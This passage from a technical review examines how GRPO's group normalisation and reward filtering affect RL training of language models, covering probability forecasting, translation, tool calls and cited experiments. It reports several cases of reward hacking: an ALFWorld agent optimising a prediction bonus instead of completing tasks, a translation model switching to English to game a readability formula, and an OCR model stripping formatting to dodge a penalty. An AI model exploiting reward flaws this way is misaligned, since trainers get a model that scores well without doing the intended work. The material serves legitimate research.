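In another test, Wang and colleagues trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, their success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. They present this as causal evidence for their account. The result shows that agents learn less from low-variance groups, but this would happen even with perfectly accurate rewards, because a group of near-identical outcomes contains little to learn from.

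Reward variance also includes noise, so the filter can select prompts whose rewards vary by chance. On FrozenLake, it kept a clear advantage while up to 50% of the environment's behaviour was random, but the advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. At those levels, random slips spread the rewards about as much as good and bad decisions did. The filter also needs prompts to differ in variance. In a larger FrozenLake experiment with GRPO, the variances were fairly similar across prompts and filtering lowered success by 5 points.

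### Rare successes

A group's rewards can also have low variance because the agent has just begun to solve the task. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group with one success in sixteen has a sample variance of 0.0625, compared with 0.267 for an even split. If the other seven groups in the batch are evenly split, the filter drops the group with one success. GRPO would give that success an advantage of 3.87. With mean-only advantages, the group would still have about half the weight of an evenly split one.

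An appendix to *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update improves with the number of successes in the group, which is a statistical reason not to rely on a group with only one. With one success, the update can't separate the decisions that solved the task from everything else that happened in that run. But this noise comes from having too few runs, not from errors in the reward, so more runs on the same task would reduce it.

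Several methods are designed to save compute without losing hard tasks. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), which trains search agents, removes a prompt only once at least 90% of its runs succeed, so prompts that rarely succeed stay in training. Gholipour's survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists VCRL, which returns to filtered prompts later, and VIGOR, which uses the variance in a few trial runs to decide how many more to sample.

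Discarding a group also has a drawback that giving it a smaller weight avoids. Wang and colleagues note that the filtered update is generally a biased estimate of the original gradient. Because it averages over fewer groups, it has less random error only if the dropped groups are noisy enough. By their formula, dropping one of eight groups reduces the error only if that group's error variance is more than 2.1 times the average of the other seven. A prompt with a hundred times the usual error, as in the normalised example, is well above this threshold. With mean-only advantages, where the noise floor does not depend on the reward variance, dropping a group with ordinary error raises the total error variance by 14%. Filtering should therefore help less without the division by the standard deviation, which is consistent with Dr. GRPO's small gain.

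### Discarding or down-weighting

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) compares the two approaches more closely. The agent, Qwen3-4B, performed household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. It could also earn a small reward for predicting what it would observe next, with a coefficient of 0.1. If all four runs in a group failed, their rewards could differ only through this prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions.

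Group normalisation then scaled these differences up to a standard deviation of one. The effect was unusually strong because the software normalised all the steps in a group together, up to 200 of them. With the sample standard deviation, an advantage can reach about 14 among 200 steps, compared with 1.5 among four runs. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. The agent learned to make its surroundings predictable and almost stopped completing tasks. Cutting the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, as expected, because normalisation cancels the scale of the rewards.

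The final agents had these success rates on 140 games:

| Advantage | With prediction reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by standard deviation | 0.7% | 42.9% |
| Divided, all-failed groups dropped | 40.7% | not tested |
| Mean-only | 52.9% | 57.9% |

Dropping the failed groups prevented the collapse, but mean-only advantages scored 12 points higher (52.9% against 40.7%). That difference may have little to do with how each method treats failed groups. Mean-only advantages scored 15 points higher even without the prediction reward, so not dividing by the standard deviation may also have helped in groups with some successes. Each score comes from a single run, and the 95% intervals for 52.9% and 40.7% overlap. REINFORCE++, which uses batch scaling, also avoided the collapse.

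The prediction reward added noise, but the agent could also learn to exploit it. To separate the two effects, Wang replaced it with random values of the same variance that the agent could not influence. Success during training fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without any added signal. The result shows that amplified noise alone can do serious harm, although this agent never collapsed completely.

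*Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared the two kinds of advantage on software agents whose reward is 1 if the code passes and fails exactly the expected tests, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, by 1.7 points on average and made training unstable late in the run. The smaller effect is plausible for 0/1 rewards, but this too was a single run.

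### Later tests of filtering

More groups with mixed results do not guarantee a better model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that selects prompts by predicted success rate, usually aiming for one half. The filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting but improved accuracy in only some. It helped when most of the available prompts were too hard, so filtering moved training towards easier ones. A variance filter's gains on Sokoban could likewise come partly from choosing easier puzzles.

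The useful prompts also change during training. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), only around 20% of prompts produced any reward variance, and prompts could move in or out of this set as the agent improved. A filter that measures variance at each update can follow changes that a selection made before training would miss.

No filter can help if every run does the same thing. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to manage simulated crops, using GRPO with a variance filter. On two tasks where fertiliser and water reduced the profit, agents that acted without writing out their reasoning settled on doing almost nothing. Their runs then earned nearly the same reward, so the filter left nothing to train on and training stopped early. Agents that reasoned before acting kept learning and outperformed the untrained model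 in every run.

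## Probability forecasts of uncertain events

When a model forecasts whether an event will happen, the randomness of the outcome adds noise to the reward. A forecast of 70% can be right and still score badly because the event doesn't happen. All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so they are all scored against the same outcome.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts it holds.

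A common reward for a forecast $q$ is the log-likelihood of what happened, which is $\log q$ if the event occurs and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$, the expected reward and its slope are

$$R(q) = p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q), \qquad R'(q) = \frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The slope is zero only at $q = p$, so an honest forecast has the highest expected reward. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the expected reward is −0.611 for a forecast of 70%, −0.639 for 80% and −1.389 for 99%. Even a forecast of 50%, at −0.693, does much better than one of 99%. A reward whose expected value has a unique maximum at the true probability is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Another example is the negative *Brier score*, $-(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

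### Why the division rewards overconfidence

Suppose the forecasts in a group are $q_i = q + d_i$, where the $d_i$ are small, average zero and have standard deviation $s$. If the event happens, the rewards are approximately $\log q + d_i/q$. If it doesn't, they are approximately $\log(1-q) - d_i/(1-q)$. Subtracting the group mean leaves $d_i/q$ in the first case and $-d_i/(1-q)$ in the second, so the expected mean-only advantage is

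$$d_i\left(\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}\right).$$

The bracket is the slope of the expected reward, so training stops pushing the forecast when it reaches $p$.

The group's standard deviation is $s/q$ if the event happens and $s/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Dividing by it turns the two possible advantages into $d_i/s$ and $-d_i/s$, with the expected value

$$\frac{d_i}{s}\,\big(p - (1-p)\big) = \frac{d_i}{s}\,(2p-1).$$

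The result does not depend on the current forecast $q$. If the event is more likely than not, higher forecasts get a positive advantage on average, however high the forecasts already are, so training drives them towards 1. If the event is less likely than not, lower forecasts get a positive advantage on average, and training drives them towards 0.

With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.8$, the forecast is too high. The push is $0.7/0.8 - 0.3/0.2 = -0.625$ without the division and $2 \times 0.7 - 1 = +0.4$ with it. The numbers are in different units, so only their signs can be compared, and the signs are opposite.

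The same thing happens in a group of four with forecasts of 78%, 79%, 81% and 82%. The advantages of the 82% forecast are:

| Advantage | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | 0.025 | −0.102 | −0.013 |
| Normalised | 1.26 | −1.29 | 0.49 |

Under the log-likelihood reward, the highest forecast loses about four times as much if the event does not happen as it gains if the event happens. This asymmetry discourages overconfidence, but the division in group normalisation removes it.

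For closely spaced forecasts, the division in effect replaces the log-likelihood with a reward of $q$ if the event happens and $1-q$ if it doesn't. The expected value of that reward has slope $2p-1$ everywhere, so it is highest at 0 or 1. Starting from the Brier score gives the same result. In a group of two, the forecasts don't need to be close, because the higher one always gets $+1$ if the event happens and $-1$ if it doesn't, so its expected advantage is exactly $2p-1$.

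With probability forecasts, dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse the expected update, because that standard deviation depends on the outcome. In the maths case, random verifier errors only shrank the expected update. Batch scaling should avoid most of this bias, since one question's outcome barely affects a standard deviation computed over hundreds of groups.

The bias also depends on where the forecasts lie. If they are spread evenly between 1% and 99%, the rewards vary equally under either outcome, so dividing by their standard deviation scales both cases equally. The bias grows as the model learns and its forecasts gather on one side of 50%.

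### Simulated events and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec identified this effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (August 2025). Using the log-likelihood reward on synthetic yes/no events, they compared GRPO with PPO, GRPO without the division, and RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group and doesn't divide. The table also gives AUROC, the probability that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

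| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.750–0.751 | 0.751 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002–0.005 | 0.823 | 0.751 |
| PPO | 0.005–0.008 | 0.823 | 0.751 |
| RLOO | 0.002–0.004 | 0.823 | 0.751 |

Removing the division almost eliminated the calibration error. The ranges cover three versions of each algorithm, with one or ten gradient steps per batch of responses and different clipping limits. GRPO's error was 0.239 in all three, so clipping doesn't explain the error.

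That figure closely matches the derivation. A model that forecast only 1% or 99%, and favoured the correct outcome 75.1% of the time, would have an ECE of $0.99 - 0.751 = 0.239$. It would also have a lower AUROC, because it would give likely and nearly certain events the same forecast. Its accuracy wouldn't fall, since moving a forecast from 70% to 99% doesn't change which outcome it favours.

Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real biological experiments. Each prompt described a cell trait by fifteen marker genes, and the model gave a probability from 1% to 99% that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect the trait. Each group had four responses. The effect was strong for half the gene and trait pairs in the data.

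Each pair has one fixed result in this dataset, but the derivation still applies if $p is taken as the share of pairs with a strong effect among those the model can't tell apart. GRPO again produced overconfident forecasts, while PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division were well calibrated on held-out experiments.

The comparison used the checkpoint from epoch 15 of 16 for all four algorithms. GRPO's validation reward had started to fall early in training, while the other three had their best validation reward at that checkpoint. Stopping GRPO sooner would probably have improved its results, but Bereket and Leskovec wanted to see which forecasts it converged to.

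These results show no sign that the division sped up learning. It did raise accuracy in the maths experiments of Ge and colleagues, where a longer step still led towards the right answer. When a forecast is already too high, a longer step that raises it further increases the error.

### Questions from a prediction market

Earlier in 2025, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw similar overconfidence in forecasts of real events (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*). They trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with prompts that included news headlines from before the forecast date. They used each question only once, in date order, and the reward was the negative Brier score.

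With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model reasoned that Donald Trump was very unlikely to say "Ukraine" twenty times at a press event and gave a probability of zero. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, and with the other training settings unchanged, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

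The fall in extreme forecasts fits the derivation but doesn't by itself establish better calibration, because some market questions have nearly certain answers and a model could avoid the extremes by being too cautious. Turtel and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.054 for a model trained without the division, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for Polymarket's own prices. But that model's training also included 100,000 additional, automatically generated questions and extra penalties for malformed text, so we can't attribute the improvement to the missing division alone.

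The penalties addressed a different problem. Without the division, some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. Turtel and colleagues had warned that mean-only advantages could make training more sensitive to outliers, although the bounds on Brier scores limit this risk. They don't report how often the garbled answers occurred, so it's hard to weigh this problem against the gain.

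In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) also left out the division when they trained an 8-billion-parameter forecaster on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. Their aim, as in the earlier cases, was to keep training stable when the rewards in a group vary little. The argument about calibration is separate. It depends on the spread of rewards differing between outcomes, and would hold even if every reward difference were large enough to measure reliably.

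### More than two outcomes

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible answers, such as which candidate will win an election. Its agent, AlphaBet, searches a dated news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. It makes forecasts on several dates before the event is resolved, and each forecast is scored against the actual outcome.

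Their second proposition considers forecasts made from the same evidence. Let $p_k$ be the probability of outcome $k$ given that evidence, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores if $k$ turns out to be the result. Subtracting the group mean leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation, in a large group, gives the update that would be correct if the probabilities were

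$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k/(\sigma_k+\varepsilon)}{\sum_j p_j/(\sigma_j+\varepsilon)}.$$

The target is therefore wrong unless all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. Outcomes under which the scores vary little get too much weight. For three outcomes with true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a negligible $\varepsilon$, three made-up sets of standard deviations give quite different targets:

| Standard deviations of the scores | Target probabilities | Effect |
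|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 | 67%, 20%, 13% | Sharper |
| 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Flatter |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 | 38%, 46%, 15% | Shifted to the second outcome |

Ye and colleagues prove that the target is never flatter than the true distribution if more probable outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Otherwise, training can make forecasts less confident or move probability to the wrong outcome.

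For two outcomes and closely spaced forecasts around $q$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The target odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true probability is 70% and the model forecasts 50%, the target is 70%, which is correct. But once the model reaches 70%, the target moves to 84%, and if the forecasts keep following it, it moves to 93% and then 97%. This is the same drift towards certainty as in the first derivation. A model that starts at 30% has an initial target of 50%, which is too low, but the target rises as the forecasts rise.

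The target changes as the model's forecasts change, so the proposition describes the direction of training at one moment, not where a run will end. It also assumes that all the responses in a group have the same evidence. AlphaBet's sixteen runs on a question can find different articles, so its updates only approximate those in the proof.

### AlphaBet's test of the division

Ye and colleagues dropped the division because of this distortion and tested that choice in isolation. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division on 1,028 Polymarket events. They ran this comparison once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log-likelihood. The two runs in each comparison used the same data, group size, optimiser and search tools.

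The evaluation of the models covered 797 combinations of event and date, with four forecasts for each. The Brier scores below are summed over all possible outcomes, so they range from 0 to 2. Lower Brier scores and higher log-likelihoods are better.

| Training reward | Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Brier | Log-likelihood | −2.005 | −1.515 |
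| Log-likelihood | Brier score | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood | −2.127 | −1.542 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731. Training with the division therefore made its forecasts worse, while training without it made them better.

Unusable answers, which received the worst possible score, account for part of the difference in the first pair. The model trained on the Brier score with the division gave 121 unusable answers among 3,188 forecasts, while the one trained without it gave 3. Excluding these answers reduces the gap in Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.04. In the log-likelihood pair, unusable answers were rare in both runs (10 and 13), and the gap stays at about 0.09. This pair is therefore cleaner evidence that the division distorted the probabilities themselves. Neither pair suggests that removing the division makes a model more prone to malformed output,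 as Turtel and colleagues worried it might in their Polymarket experiments.

Among the usable forecasts, the accuracy of the model's top choice didn't differ significantly in either pair. Ye and colleagues split the Brier score into *reliability*, which measures calibration, and *resolution*, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Reliability accounted for most of the worsening in the score. The models trained with the division were overconfident, so the distortion was sharpening, one of the three that the proposition allows.

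In several of the earlier comparisons, removing the division could also change the weight of a KL penalty or entropy bonus relative to the reward. AlphaBet's training has neither term, so this comparison avoids that problem. Its optimiser, Adam, also cancels much of the change in overall scale. The main remaining weakness is that each version was trained only once, and the paper's confidence intervals cover variation between questions, not between runs.

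Accuracy also stayed broadly similar across training checkpoints, so dropping the division did not obviously slow learning. AlphaBet's full system, trained for longer without the division, lowered the Brier score to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Much of that gain came from training on several dates per event, since a version trained on one date per event reached only 0.668 and 47.2%.

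### Replacing the outcome with a frequency

Removing the division corrects the average update, but each update still depends on one chance outcome. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to predict the winners of American football games in progress, and found that rewarding the actual outcome failed. They attribute the failure to the noise in a single outcome and to damage the policy gradient did to the model's written reasoning. The division may therefore not be the only cause of poor calibration in this kind of training.

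To fix this, they scored each forecast against the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. They also avoided applying the gradient to the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by excluding the reasoning from the update. With direct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

Scoring forecasts against the past frequency of an outcome would also remove the bias introduced by dividing by the standard deviation. If teams won 70% of past games from a given position, the reward would compare every forecast in the group with 70%, whoever wins the current game, so the standard deviation would no longer depend on the result. When forecasts are nearly correct, the division would still turn tiny differences between them into full-size advantages, and errors in the estimated frequency would matter more.

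## Translations rewarded for accuracy and readability

Trainers often want a response to have several qualities, and the simplest approach is to score each one separately and add the scores. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this approach in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO to translate English into easily readable Japanese, learned to write English instead.

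The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. BLEURT, a neural network, rates a translation's accuracy by comparing it with a reference translation. jReadability, a formula, estimates how easy a Japanese text is for learners of the language. Given a sentence about how technology had changed people's lives over the past decade, the trained model returned a simpler English sentence on the same subject, which scored 0.57 for accuracy and 0.99 for readability, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation from a model trained with the paper's own method scored 0.69 and 0.40, a total of 1.09.

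The formula explains the high readability score. In PyPI's *jReadability*, a Python package that computes it, a text starts with 11.724 points and loses some for long sentences and for its percentages of native Japanese words, Japanese words of Chinese origin, verbs and particles. A Japanese greeting followed by a remark about the weather gets 6.4, near the top of the intended scale, which ends at 6.5. The fourteen-word English sentence would get about 10.9 if the software found no Japanese words, verbs or particles in it. (Ichihara and colleagues report readability on a smaller scale.)

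The accuracy score fell when the model switched to English, but it had too little influence on the advantages to prevent the switch.

### How much each term counts

Let the total reward be $R = \sum_j R_j$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ within the group, and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of term $i$. Ichihara and colleagues measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage $A = (R-\mu)/\sigma$. The covariance of $R_i$ with $A$ is its covariance with $R$ divided by $\sigma$, and $A$ has a standard deviation of 1, so

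$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

If the terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the total reward is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. For two such terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, $\sigma = \sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The first term supplies 4% of the variance of the advantages and the second 96%.

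A term can also have negative influence. For two terms with correlation $\rho$, the first term's correlation with the advantage is $(\sigma_1 + \rho\sigma_2)/\sigma$, which is negative whenever $\rho < -\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, this happens when the correlation is below −0.2. Responses that do better on the first term then tend to get lower advantages, so training makes that term worse.

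This could well have happened to accuracy in the translation task. On the test texts, the untrained Llama model's BLEURT scores had standard deviations between 0.047 and 0.093, depending on the kind of text, and its readability scores had standard deviations between 0.161 and 0.225. With these standard deviations, accuracy's influence turns negative when the correlation between the two scores falls below a threshold, which ranges from −0.29 to −0.41 across the kinds of text. Ichihara and colleagues found a negative correlation when they trained with their own method, though it stayed far from −1. The standard deviations also include differences between source texts, so the ratio within a group may be different, but readability had the larger standard deviation throughout the GRPO run they plotted.

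None of this depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Mean-only advantages, as in Dr. GRPO, have the same correlations with the terms, because dividing all the advantages in a group by one number changes no correlation. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation by writing each advantage as the centred total reward times a factor shared by the whole group. In its example with three terms, one term accounts for 91.1% of the total's variance. The method divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between terms (2.32 in this example) instead of the total's standard deviation (3.94). This increases every advantage by 70%, but the term with the widest spread still dominates.

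Dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the update when the terms conflict. Suppose accuracy and readability each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their correlation is −0.95. Most of the differences cancel in the sum, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.063. If advantages are computed by subtracting the mean alone, the group produces a small update. Group normalisation enlarges the remaining differences almost sixteenfold, which gives the group as much weight as one in which some translations are better in both respects.

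### Normalising each term first

The method in *MO-GRPO* is *per-component normalisation*. It subtracts the group mean from each reward term and divides by that term's own group standard deviation, and only then adds the terms:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{R_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \varepsilon}.$$

The scale of each term now cancels separately. Multiplying the readability score by ten therefore has no effect if $\varepsilon$ is negligible, whereas it would change GRPO's ranking of the translations.

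To find each term's influence, note that every normalised term has variance 1. The variance of the sum is therefore $K$ plus the correlations between all ordered pairs of different terms, and

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\rho_{ij}}{\sqrt{K+\sum_{j}\sum_{l\neq j}\rho_{jl}}}.$$

With per-component normalisation, each of $K$ uncorrelated terms has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, whatever the terms' original standard deviations. For two terms with correlation $\rho$, both have a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, which is never negative. With three or more correlated terms, these values can differ between terms. In the example from Hu and colleagues, two of the three terms are nearly duplicates, and per-component normalisation would give them correlations of 0.90 with the advantage and the third 0.53.

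Suppose a group contains the two outputs quoted earlier and two invented translations that fall between them:

| Output | Accuracy | Readability | Mean-only advantage | Normalised advantage | Per-component advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but difficult Japanese | 0.69 | 0.40 | −0.23 | −1.38 | −0.44 |
| Simpler Japanese | 0.68 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| Simple Japanese | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
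| English | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 1.41 | −0.19 |

Both ways of using the summed reward give the English output the largest advantage. After per-component normalisation, its large loss in accuracy outweighs its gain in readability, and the two compromises get positive advantages.

*GDPO* (2026) applies the same normalisation to each reward and adds a final step that rescales the advantages across the batch.

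Ichihara and colleagues first tested the idea on a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with random payoffs. Each of the fifty options had a hidden value $\mu_k$ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The agent received three rewards, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. The first and third were $\mu_k$ plus noise, and the second was $\mu_k$ plus noise minus a tenth of the first reward. Over five random seeds with groups of eight, per-component normalisation found better options sooner than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, which improved the second and third rewards slowly or not at all.

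Per-component normalisation succeeds here more by suppressing noise than by balancing different goals, because the same option is best for all three rewards. If the agent chooses at random and the second reward includes the same draw of the first, noise makes up 91% of the variance of the summed reward. Per-component normalisation cuts this share to 16%, mostly by shrinking the very noisy first reward.

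### The translation results

For the main experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about three billion parameters on translation data from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on texts from 2024. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of its untrained version, considering both accuracy and readability. Each cell gives accuracy, readability and the win rate against the untrained model:

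| Training | Sarashina | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.70, – | 0.67, 0.66, – | 0.65, 0.67, – |
| GRPO | 0.62, 0.86, 66.0% | 0.65, 0.74, 53.0% | 0.60, 0.90, 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.67, 0.73, 68.4% | 0.67, 0.66, 69.6% | 0.63, 0.77, 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69, 0.76, 76.8% | 0.67, 0.67, 88.8% | 0.66, 0.69, 68.8% |

GRPO lowered accuracy in every model, while MO-GRPO raised it or left it unchanged and had the highest win rate. On Sarashina, a model built for Japanese, MO-GRPO came close to the 0.70 accuracy that GRPO reached with BLEURT as its only reward. Larger groups made GRPO's problem worse, with Sarashina's readability rising from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.64 as the group grew from two to six. Training with a larger group follows the summed reward more precisely, even if the sum favours the wrong outputs.

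The win rates need some caution. Qwen's two scores barely changed under MO-GRPO, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time, so its preferences must reflect improvements that neither score measures. No humans rated the translations, and the results have no error margins.

Removing only the division by the standard deviation helped with Japanese. This comparison isolates the effect better than some earlier ones because this version of Dr. GRPO kept the division by response length. The KL penalty may explain part of the improvement, because it gains weight relative to the reward when the trainer stops dividing by a standard deviation below 1. In the Chinese version of the task, the readability score had a standard deviation of about 1 or more across test texts, so the division should matter less. Dr. GRPO was not consistently better than GRPO on this version. Its accuracy was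 lower with Llama (0.60 vs. 0.62) and higher with Qwen (0.73 vs. 0.71).

Llama again abandoned the target language when it trained for Chinese. Ichihara and colleagues then closed the loophole by giving any output not in Chinese a very bad readability score:

| Training | Not Chinese, original reward | Win rate | Not Chinese, with penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
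| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

With the penalty, MO-GRPO's lead over GRPO in win rate shrank from 38.5 points to 2.5. Most of GRPO's deficit therefore arose because the readability score was flawed and also had a large influence, and fixing either problem was enough to remove most of it. The penalty also widened the readability term's spread further. Under GRPO, the term with the widest spread has the most influence, and that now helped produce the translations the trainers wanted.

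Two larger models showed smaller effects. GRPO raised the readability of Qwen2.5-7B's Japanese from 0.66 to 0.69 without reducing its accuracy. On Llama3-8B, GRPO reduced accuracy from 0.59 to 0.57, whereas MO-GRPO raised it to 0.62.

A separate ablation supports the explanation based on spread. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-1.5B with two kinds of reward, one being the model's certainty about its own answers. Accuracy peaked early and then declined when the rewards were added at their original scales, but stayed near its peak when each was normalised before being added.

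### Quality against length

Per-component normalisation can also prevent a model from learning much at all. In an instruction-following task, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a second reward that is highest when the answer's length is within 10% of a reference answer's. Each cell gives the reward model's score and the length reward:

| Training | Qwen | Llama |
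|---|---|---|
| None | 5.55, 0.42 | 5.26, 0.42 |
| GRPO | 5.81, 0.36 | 5.56, 0.37 |
| Dr. GRPO | 6.24, 0.34 | 5.90, 0.34 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.51, 0.44 | 5.28, 0.42 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the first score at the expense of the second, while MO-GRPO barely changed either. Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO's result the right outcome when two equally important rewards conflict. The scores probably changed little because MO-GRPO adds two normalised advantages, and their sum has variance $2(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards. The sum therefore shrinks towards zero as $\rho$ approaches −1.

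But a developer who had included the length reward only as a mild check on rambling would see a model that had learned almost nothing. The experiment has no independent judge of the answers, so it can't show which model wrote the best ones.

### When equal influence amplifies noise

Giving every term the same influence treats them all as equally important, even though the formula contains no explicit weights. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a poor choice when one goal matters more than another, such as safety over style, or when some scores are more reliable than others.

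Li and colleagues raised the reliability problem about group normalisation in the DARLING paper, but here it arises between the terms of a single reward. Suppose the translations in a group differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.06 but are almost equally readable, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Each score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Noise accounts for 18% of the variance in the plain sum. After per-component normalisation it accounts for 52%, because the readability term, which is 94% noise, now counts as much as accuracy. In the bandit test, per-component normalisation reduced the noise because the noisiest term had the widest spread.

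*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that a term with little spread is probably noisy. It normalises each term but then weights it by its standard deviation, which cancels the normalisation. The result is the centred sum of the rewards divided by the sum of their standard deviations. For terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, the same as under GRPO, and only the divisor changes, from 5.10 to 6. As with whole groups, we can't tell from a small spread alone which assumption is right.

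A fixed scale can correct for differences in units without magnifying every near-tie. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each score's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. The model did not abandon accuracy for readability, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for each group. They also warn that typical scores vary between kinds of text. Llama's average readability, for example, was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media. Subtracting each group's mean would remove that difference, but not differences in spread. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also freezes each reward's mean and standard deviation, partly because these statistics change quickly early in training.

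Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that giving reward terms equal influence can do harm. They trained a model to convert document pages into text, using a reward with thirty-four terms. Twelve of these were penalties that are zero unless a particular error occurs. If one of eight transcriptions incurs a penalty of 0.05 and the others none, per-component normalisation gives it −2.65 on that term, the same as for a penalty of 1. One of the penalties was for formatting that the original page didn't have. When they trained with this normalisation, the model avoided that penalty by removing all formatting. Its formatting score collapsed and its overall score fell.

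Adding the terms at their original scales in another run hadn't worked either. The formatting term became the largest influence on the ranking within ten steps, and the model got worse at tables. Rangapur and colleagues settled on hand-tuned weights for groups of related terms. A group's weight shrinks automatically when its average standard deviation falls below 0.05. At 0.02, for example, the weight drops to 40% of the original. They can exempt a group if its scores are similar because the model is stuck, not because it has mastered the skill.

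## Tool calls rewarded for format and correctness

A language model that uses software tools has to choose the right tool, fill in its parameters and write the call in a format that a program can read. *GDPO*, which NVIDIA researchers released in January 2026, covers training for this task with one reward for format and one for correctness. The GDPO method normalises each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues had done for translation, and also applies a form of batch scaling. Ichihara and colleagues wanted to stop one term from dominating the sum, whereas the NVIDIA team objected that GRPO gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages.

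### Different rewards, same advantages

Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn 0 or 1 for format and 0 or 1 for correctness. The table shows the advantages for three pairs of total rewards, using the sample standard deviation as *GDPO* does:

| Totals | Group normalisation | Mean-only | Per-component normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
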